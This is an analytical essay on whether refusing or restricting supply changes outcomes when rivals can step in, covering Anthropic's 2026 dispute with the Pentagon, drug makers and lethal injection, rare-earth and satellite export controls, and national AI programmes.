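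Refusing can also make things worse. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do it with more enthusiasm. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people are specially responsible for what they themselves do. A company that only wants to avoid taking part can reason the same way, but one that wants less of the work done has to consider who would replace it.

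### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used image recognition to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology, and in spring 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking it to stop. That June Google said it would let the contract expire in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

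Maven continued without Google, and the data-analysis company Palantir became a major supplier. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) puts the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts at more than $1 billion. Google's exit may have slowed the project in its early years, but there is no public estimate of how much.

The refusal had a clearer effect on Google, which also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in October 2018, partly because of its new principles. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025. By May 2026, it was one of the companies whose AI was available to the Pentagon for "any lawful use", according to *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026).

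### Face recognition for the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted their face recognition products within a few days of each other. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition tool for a year, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed it.

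These decisions did little to reduce the supply. Microsoft said it was not selling to American police departments anyway, and specialist companies such as NEC and Idemia, which already supplied many police forces, made no such promise. Neither did Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs taken from the internet. Clearview said that about 2,400 American police agencies used its tool in 2020 and about 3,100 in 2021. Clearview was already growing before the pauses, so these self-reported figures don't show how many customers it gained from Amazon.

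Microsoft's condition was aimed at Congress, which had little to lose by ignoring it. Police forces could still buy face recognition from specialist vendors, so the pause created no shortage for a new law to end. The pause may have added to public pressure for regulation, but several cities had banned police use of face recognition before the companies acted.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is a better test because Anthropic was hard to replace. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). Claude was also part of Maven, the department's AI programme for analysing intelligence and identifying targets.

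The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the disputed terms. Anthropic had always prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked it to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

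The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He argued, as a buyer, that the company could be replaced, saying that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". The table combines dates from the court's order, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and other reports.

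| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company; OpenAI reaches its own agreement with the Pentagon |
| Early March | The department formally labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk and orders its products removed within 180 days |
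| 26 March | A federal court in California suspends the directives and one of two legal designations |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington, D.C., declines to suspend the other |
| 1 May | The Pentagon clears eight other companies for its classified networks |
| 27 August | The California court rules that the measures before it were unlawful |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain |
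| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

### How good were the replacements?

The Pentagon took nearly eight months to replace Claude. In March, officials expected the replacement to take more than a month, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*, while Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, thought recertifying other systems for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months. In September, the department expected to have all classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 20 October that the department had withdrawn Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline.

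Replacing Claude also made a good deal of work for the department and its contractors. Palantir had built parts of Maven with Claude's coding tool and had to rebuild them, according to Air Force Times. Some Pentagon staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to automate tasks.

The substitutes did not equal Anthropic's models for every purpose. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, which has unusual hacking ability, despite the ban.

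But these costs came from losing Claude altogether. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying it for everything except the two prohibited uses, so the narrower question is whether the department can now turn to another company for those two uses.

OpenAI's contract gives a partial answer. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company allows "all lawful purposes" but has red lines against mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers, keeps its own safeguards in place and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that this arrangement protects its limits better than Anthropic's contract protected Anthropic's.

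OpenAI's wording on weapons is weak because it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The technical limits may matter more, because OpenAI does not put its models on devices in the field, where it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need them. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that OpenAI's claims about surveillance appear "misleading at best".

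On 2 March, OpenAI announced a contract amendment that bans the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's supporters had by then pushed the Claude app to number one in the App Store, and OpenAI published details of its deal under pressure. The amendment came days after Anthropic's refusal, so the refusal probably contributed to it. But OpenAI says it held the same red lines, so it might have sought the wording anyway in a quieter negotiation.

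The other suppliers seem to have secured fewer limits on use. Curry reports that Google and SpaceX's xAI agreed to allow any lawful use, and DW quotes a department statement about "lawful operational use". Unless their contracts contain undisclosed limits, the department has suppliers for any use it considers legal.

It is unclear whether the department wanted the two prohibited uses. OpenAI says the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. If so, Anthropic's limit on surveillance would have changed nothing in the short run, but it would have mattered if the department later changed its plans or its reading of the law.

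### The buyer's leverage

An ordinary buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can switch to another supplier. In July 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million over two years, so it stood to lose roughly $100 million a year if the department simply left.

Hegseth's threat put far more at stake because it also covered other customers. A company that sold anything to the military would have had to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. The lawsuit gave Anthropic a reason to estimate high, but some of the harm was already visible. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for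 work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government require companies to supply what it needs for national defence. That would have forced Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The California court pointed out that this threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the other threat implied it was a danger.

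Neither threat made Anthropic give way. It may have valued its limits more than what it expected to lose, or expected the courts to remove most of the threat. In August, Judge Rita Lin removed part of it by ruling against the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, but accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

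The appeals court ruled two to one for the department on a separate exclusion, made under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) expects it to do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

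The argument for the department's position is that a government at war cannot depend on a supplier that may object to how it fights. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company can decline the government's business but cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

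Anthropic's punishment may have influenced other companies. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the appeals court's ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A developer that accepted the Pentagon's terms to avoid a similar dispute would have no reason to say so, and its agreement would look like evidence that rivals are always willing to take the work.

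### When almost every supplier refused

The replacement argument should be weakest when no willing rival is left. Drug makers nearly created that situation for American states that execute prisoners by lethal injection.

| Date | Restriction | How states responded |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stops producing it after Italy objects to its use in executions | Several states had already imported some from a small London wholesaler; many then switched to pentobarbital, another sedative |
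| July 2011 | Lundbeck, the Danish maker of pentobarbital, stops its distributors from supplying prisons | States use up their stocks, then turn to pharmacies that mix drugs to order |
| December 2011 | The European Union requires official permission to export such drugs | Some states try other drugs, including the sedative midazolam |
| May 2016 | Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions, closing the last open source of approved ones | More states hide their suppliers' names or approve other methods |

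The restrictions caused long delays in some states. South Carolina carried out no executions between May 2011 and September 2024, and its officials said they could not get the drugs. It resumed executions after a 2023 law let it keep its suppliers secret. Ohio has executed nobody since July 2018. Its governor has repeatedly postponed executions, citing the risk that drug makers would stop selling the state medicines for patients in its hospitals and elsewhere.

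The national figures are harder to interpret. Executions fell from 52 in 2009 to 11 in 2021, but they had been falling since a peak of 98 in 1999, and the pandemic delayed many of those planned for 2020 and 2021. By 2025 the number was above 40 again. South Carolina is better evidence because it had prisoners ready for execution and a government that wanted to proceed.

Some of the replacements may have been worse for prisoners. In July 2014 Arizona used midazolam and a painkiller to execute Joseph Wood, who took nearly two hours to die. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025. The drug makers denied states their usual method for years, but states determined to carry out executions eventually found another.

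Drug makers lost almost no revenue by refusing to supply executions, which used a tiny amount of each drug, and they avoided having a medicine associated with killing. The small quantities also helped the states, because one willing pharmacy could supply all the doses a state needed. AI developers give up much more revenue when they turn down a large customer, and a single rival with enough computing power can replace all the developers that refuse.

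### What happens when people feel replaceable?

The replacement argument may also change what people are willing to do. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered people €10 to agree to the killing of a laboratory mouse. In one version, each person decided alone about one mouse, which lived if they refused. In another, eight people decided at the same time, and all eight mice died if even one person agreed.

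About 46% of people who decided alone agreed to the killing, compared with nearly 60% of those in groups. People were more willing to agree when they thought their own decision was less likely to matter. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment about donations to charity, and it grew stronger when people repeated the task.

The group members were right that refusing would probably save nothing. If each of the other seven had a 46% chance of agreeing, the same as people deciding alone, the chance that all seven would refuse was 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%. One person's refusal would then save 0.1 mice on average, compared with one mouse for someone deciding alone. Yet roughly 40% of group members gave up the €10, so many had a reason to refuse that did not depend on the result.

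Most of the extra deaths came from the rule that one person's choice was enough to kill the mice. Eight people who each behaved exactly as they would alone would still have saved the mice less than 1% of the time. A market with many able suppliers works similarly, because a buyer needs only one of them to accept.

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the excuse that someone else would do it anyway more directly in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They compared how willing people were to take a selfish action when another participant could take it if they refused, and when nobody else could. Being replaceable made people more selfish only when there was no social norm against the action, meaning that people did not generally regard it as immoral.

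This may help explain why drug makers stayed more united than AI companies. Medicine has a strong norm against using treatments to kill, whereas engineers and the public disagree about military AI. A refusal could therefore have an effect even when a rival takes the contract, if it helps establish a norm that later makes other companies less willing to do such work. Google's experience is not encouraging, since its pledge lasted less than seven years. Both experiments also involved individuals with small sums at stake, while a company's managers answer to shareholders for much larger ones.

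### Should a developer pause if its rivals won't?

AI developers also apply the replacement argument to their own safety commitments. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. It argues in the new policy that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

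Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm.

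Anthropic's reasoning is strongest on quality and speed, because its closest rivals are good enough to take the lead quickly. If Anthropic were two months ahead and paused for six, the most advanced AI would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and a rival would then lead for four months. The reasoning is weaker on whether a pause would change what rivals do. If a leading company paused publicly and presented its evidence of danger, it might persuade a government to restrict everyone, or lead other companies' employees to press for the same. No leading developer has tried this, so nobody knows how likely these responses are.

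OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before releasing dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would stay more protective than the other developer.

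Relaxing safeguards in response to a rival makes some sense, since OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help from the rival's model. But a second unsafe model can still add to the harm by reaching people who would never have tried the first. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the conditions for relaxing its safeguards had been met, while losing customers to the rival. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the company, said the change showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governs its decisions.

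If several developers adopted the same clause, one careless release could permit all of them to weaken their safeguards. Each company's restraint also has an effect that the replacement argument leaves out, because OpenAI has no grounds under the clause to relax its safeguards as long as Anthropic and Google keep strong ones on their high-risk models.

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms, so it accepted the replacement argument in one case and rejected it in the other. The two decisions can be consistent, because a developer that refuses a customer's terms loses revenue but can keep building better models, while one that pauses for a long time could lose the technical lead on which its influence depends. The Pentagon's threat narrowed this difference, since a developer that loses billions of dollars in revenue can afford fewer chips.

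## How long does leverage last once it is used?

A restriction gives its target a reason to find or build an alternative, and the restricting party's leverage lasts until that alternative is ready. A target that expects a restriction can start early. The Pentagon needed nearly eight months to replace Claude, after which Anthropic had little left to withhold from it. Controls on some software have failed almost as soon as someone published it, while the world still depends on China for refined rare earths 16 years after China first used them as leverage.

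### Building an alternative at a loss

In Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion, each government first decides whether to tax, restrict or subsidise what its own firms buy. Then the hegemon, the powerful country that controls an important input, makes its demands. Governments can't change their policies at that point, because it is too late to start building something like a payment system after losing access to one.

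Suppose a country's banks earn $100 million a year using a payment system controlled by a foreign hegemon. If the country neglects its own system, the banks would earn only $50 million a year after a cut-off, so the hegemon can demand up to $50 million a year for continued access. If the country instead bans the foreign system and develops its own, the banks earn $70 million a year and the hegemon can demand nothing. That is $30 million less than the banks earn with the foreign system, but $20 million more than the country would keep if the hegemon demanded the full $50 million.

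The country bans the foreign system because its own system improves as more local banks use it. Any bank that stays with the foreign system weakens the country's outside option. In the simplest version of the model, every country bans the hegemon's service and the hegemon loses all its power. Clayton and colleagues call this an extreme result, and in their general model countries tend to move away only partly. Each departure can prompt others, because it makes the shared system less useful to those that remain. All the countries end up worse off than if nobody had been able to make threats.

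Even a small alternative source sharply reduces a supplier's leverage over a buyer that depended on it for nearly everything, so a target rarely needs to replace its whole supply.

### Promising restraint

The hegemon in this example would do better if it could promise to demand no more than $10 million a year. The country would then keep $90 million by using the foreign system, compared with $70 million from its own. It would stay, and the hegemon would collect $10 million a year instead of nothing. Any limit below $30 million would also give the country a reason to stay. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this is one reason powerful countries set up bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose rules restrict them too.

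The promise works only if the target believes it. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives the example of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China have together spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou). Russia and China would probably have wanted their own systems for military use anyway. Galileo is better evidence, because most of the countries that paid for it were American allies.

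The United States has also struggled to make lasting promises about AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that sorted countries into three tiers and gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips. The rules angered allies in the middle tier, but each country knew what it could buy. The Trump administration cancelled the rules four months later, before the main obligations took effect, and did not replace them with a new framework.

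A hegemon that holds back also gives up concessions it could have won, and it gains nothing in return if the target will build an alternative regardless. If China means to replace Nvidia whatever Washington does, the United States loses little by using its leverage while it has it. Promising restraint is more useful with an ally that would invest in a substitute only if it expected restrictions.

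### Rare earths in 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as the strong magnets in electric motors. In September 2010 Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stalled. China denied imposing an embargo, and Japanese customs data show no obvious pattern. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, conclude that the disruption was a real attempt at coercion. They chose the case because a dominant seller and a dependent buyer made it look ideal for a sanction to succeed.

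Japan adjusted before the embargo did much damage. Some companies had large stocks. Santoku, a rare earths company, held a year's supply of magnet waste it could have recycled, but its customers asked it to expand the reserve to two years rather than use it. Smuggling was also easy, because the trade is so small that part of one ship's cargo could meet a substantial fraction of Japan's normal demand. China ended the embargo once Japan had returned the captain, so the pressure may have helped win that limited concession, but it did not change Japan's position on the islands.

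Japanese manufacturers also learned to use less rare earth material. According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, government and industry measures cut Japan's total demand for rare earths to 30% below its 2010 level. Some of the fall had other causes, such as the switch from fluorescent tubes to LED lights, which need less yttrium. But demand for some elements didn't recover when supplies returned, so Chinese producers lost those sales permanently.

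The restrictions may even have helped the industries they threatened. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that the restrictions prompted foreign manufacturers to develop new technology, and that such responses can leave them better off.

### Rare earths since 2025

Buyers had reduced their use of rare earths, but they had not built much supply outside China. In 2024 China still refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets. Its share of magnet production had risen from about 50% in 2005 to 94%.

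China was therefore able to use the same leverage again. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers cut production or temporarily closed factories. China later granted licences and exports recovered, but magnets made outside China still sold at a significant premium.

China's share of rare earth refining, the largest of any country, fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). It will fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on schedule. For a buyer whose purchases match these shares, the power formula implies that a drop from 90% to 85% reduces the loss from a cut-off by about 18%, and a drop from 90% to 70% reduces it by about 48%.

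The fall up to 2025 came from new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. Refineries take years to plan and build, so most of the fall can't be a response to the 2025 controls. It looks more like the advance preparation in Clayton and colleagues' model, although the companies may have expected demand to grow.

In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which also covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. In November it suspended them for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April 2025 licences are still in force.

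A two-month extension is too short to count as a promise of restraint, but it may slow the construction of rival refineries. Suppose a new refinery outside China needs $15 a kilogram to cover its costs, and the price is $25 when Chinese controls are in force and $10 when they aren't. A refinery that runs all the time breaks even only if the controls are in force at least a third of the time. If investors expect China to keep suspending them, nobody will build the refinery without a subsidy or a guaranteed price, and China can still restore the controls later.

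China can also offer relief to some countries and not others. *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (Kumar, 2026) argues that steady pressure keeps the affected countries united, while selective relief tempts some of them to abandon joint efforts to find other suppliers. Selective relief may preserve China's leverage as well as a promise of restraint would, without China giving up the option to use that leverage.

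### American satellites

American satellite makers lost business much faster than Chinese rare earth producers did. In March 1999 Congress moved the licensing of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department and reclassified the satellites as munitions, which put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
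| American share of the world market, from the industry | 73% in 1998 | 62% in 1999, then 52% |
| American share of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% in 1995–1999 | 38% in January–July 2000 |
| American satellite exports | $1.06 billion in 1998 | $637 million in 1999 |

The contract figures come from an industry column in Satellite Today (2000). Satellite orders are few and large, so a seven-month share can change a lot by chance, but all three measures fell.

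The cause is disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports that an industry association's study blamed the new rules, while the State Department pointed to stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* also argues that people often overstate the effect of the rules. Worldwide manufacturing revenue fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to less than $10 billion in 1999, which could explain part of the fall in exports but not the fall in market share.

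Individual orders are better evidence that the rules mattered. According to The Space Review, the operator Arabsat bought two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003 instead of from its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium for one satellite after tiring of the approval process. A manager at Com Dev, a Canadian parts supplier, said in Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) that the company had reduced its dependence on American suppliers because licensing delays were "unacceptable". Thales Alenia Space in Europe designed satellites with no American parts, and it could launch these satellites on Chinese rockets.

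These cases show that American companies lost some orders because of the rules, but not how many. Orders from American operators would be a useful comparison, because those operators needed no export licence to buy at home. If American manufacturers lost those orders just as quickly, the rules would explain little of the decline.

The losses seemed likely to last. In Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), William Reinsch called the market share "permanently lost". Reinsch was not a neutral source, since he had overseen export controls at the Commerce Department when it lost control of satellite licensing. The United States loosened the rules in 2014, but by then some foreign manufacturers had spent years designing American parts out of their products.

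### Encryption and drug ingredients

In the 1990s the United States also classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry lobbied against the rules. The government had largely dismantled them by 2000.

When a rare earth supplier stops selling, the supply falls because each additional magnet needs more metal. Software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy, so a control on it has to stop every copy, and a single leak can supply everyone permanently. In the leakage formula, this means other suppliers can expand without limit at the existing price, so leakage approaches 100%. The encryption rules could still affect companies that sold software openly, because they had more to lose by breaking the law than an anonymous programmer did.

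Illegal drugs are an intermediate case, because someone has to make each batch but a small producer can do it. According to *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy*, American controls on drug ingredients in 1989 and 2006 affected the availability of cocaine only temporarily, and the cause of the drops in availability is unclear because similar efforts elsewhere have not had the same effect.

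The new suppliers can also be worse than the old ones. The Czech methamphetamine market consisted mostly of small producers when the country restricted the drug's ingredients. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* finds that organised crime groups and foreign nationals then became more involved, while the overall number of arrests did not change.

### What determines the speed?

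| Good | What a new supplier needs | How soon buyers had a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | A copy of the code | As soon as someone published it |
| Drug ingredients | Another source of chemicals | Cuts in supply were temporary |
| Commercial satellites | A factory, which European companies already had | American companies' share of contracts halved within about 16 months |
| Refined rare earths | New plants, scarce equipment, expertise and committed buyers | China still refined 91% 14 years after the embargo |

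Satellite buyers could switch quickly because European manufacturers already had factories and experienced engineers. Anyone who wants to replace Chinese refining has to build most of the industry first. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* estimates that critical mineral refineries outside the leading countries cost 20% to more than 150% extra to build and 50% extra to run.

Manufacturers that use rare earths could easily afford higher prices for them. Tripling the price would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. The IEA estimates that meeting the demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, while full Chinese controls would put $6.5 trillion of production at risk each year.

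Equipment and expertise are harder to buy. Only one supplier outside China makes the equipment for an important process for improving magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. Some equipment takes years to arrive. Engineers then have to adjust the process until the product meets customers' specifications, which takes experience that no manual fully records.

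New producers also need customers who will stay when Chinese prices fall. Customers want to see a working product before signing a long contract, but lenders want to see that contract before funding the factory. Governments can break this deadlock by guaranteeing a price or paying part of the construction cost. For a typical rare earth refinery, the IEA calculates that price support raises the annual rate of return by 2.4 percentage points and costs the government $18 million a year, while a construction grant raises it by 1.3 points and costs $3.5 million a year. The grant gives almost three times as much extra return per dollar, but it doesn't protect the owner if prices collapse later.

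A stockpile can protect a target while it builds an alternative source of supply. The IEA puts the net operating cost of storing a year's worth of the imports at risk at about $200 million for all countries outside China combined. That would let buyers refuse a demand for a year, but they would be as exposed as before once the stock ran out. A stored copy of an open-weight AI model offers the same protection and doesn't run out.

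### What governments built after June 2026

When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June 2026, foreign politicians reacted within days. European and Canadian leaders worried that Washington could cut off their projects too (Martindale, 2026, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. In India, people proposed a national AI fund of $5 billion a year (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*).

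A proposal gives a country an outside option only once the proposal has become working capacity. Most of the large national AI programmes also began before the withdrawal, so they can't be a response to it. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes several of these programmes.

| Country | Announced | Already in place by mid-2026 | Continuing dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £750 million supercomputer in 2030 | Public AI computing power up from 2 to 21 exaflops in a year | American frontier models |
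| United Arab Emirates | Data-centre campus of 5 gigawatts | Falcon open-weight models; about $148 billion reportedly invested at home and abroad | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion of investment | Arabic-language models | American technology rules |
| India | $5 billion annual fund, proposed only | Models for Indian languages | Foreign capital and chips |

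The European Union plans four or five data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even if it builds all five, together they will hold fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which already has about 550,000.

Many of these projects don't reduce dependence on the United States much. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an index by the think tank CNAS in which about 70% of the tracked projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A country that moves its work from an American cloud company to a national data centre full of Nvidia chips no longer depends on the cloud company, but it still needs Washington's permission to buy more chips.

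Such a project may even increase American leverage. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology. Once it has built a campus designed around Nvidia chips, it will have more to lose if the United States refuses to sell it the next generation. The chips it already owns would keep working, so this leverage would grow gradually as they became outdated.

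There is less evidence on how buyers changed their purchasing. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends using at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. But it notes that many organisations had already made similar arrangements because prices, products and suppliers change quickly. A week before the withdrawal, the US government had also told its national security agencies to use a range of suppliers. So a company that added a second supplier in July may have been planning to do so anyway.

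### What can a middle-sized country replace?

A middle-sized country can realistically replace some layers of the AI supply chain but not others. The costs below are rough estimates from *Sovereign by necessity?*.

| Layer | Can it be replaced? | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting open-weight models to local needs | Yes | Less than $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training staff | Yes | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
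| Running models for government and essential services | Yes, with imported chips | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Training frontier models | No | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres |
| Making advanced AI chips | No | Far beyond a national AI budget |

Chips are the hardest layer to replace. Even with China's resources behind it, Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

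Training a frontier model is also out of reach for most countries, because the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. But matching an older model gets cheaper over time, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the budget used for today's best model could match that model in about 27 months, or sooner if hardware gets cheaper. It would also need researchers with the right experience, and few countries have enough of them.

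Downloading a model is usually a better fallback than training one. The best open-weight models are only about three to ten months behind the best closed ones, and their developers have already paid for the training. A government would still need hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $1.6 million at the 2025 average price of about $25,600 for an H200-generation chip. A hundred such systems would cost $164 million, which many middle-sized countries could afford, though buildings, power and staff would add to the cost.

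The government should store the weights itself rather than rely on a company to host the model. In July 2026, reports that the United States was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models led two groups of technology companies to object publicly. Washington could order American hosting services to remove a model, but it couldn't delete copies stored in other countries.

A stored model would keep most public services running and could do much of the routine work of defending computer networks, but it would be less useful against attackers with a better model. Britain has strong AI researchers and its own testing institute, yet it depends on American companies for frontier models, and more spending on data centres won't change that. Britain can ask Washington for published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies. By Clayton and colleagues' reasoning, the United States would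 have an interest in agreeing, since an ally that trusts those guarantees has less reason to pay for a substitute.
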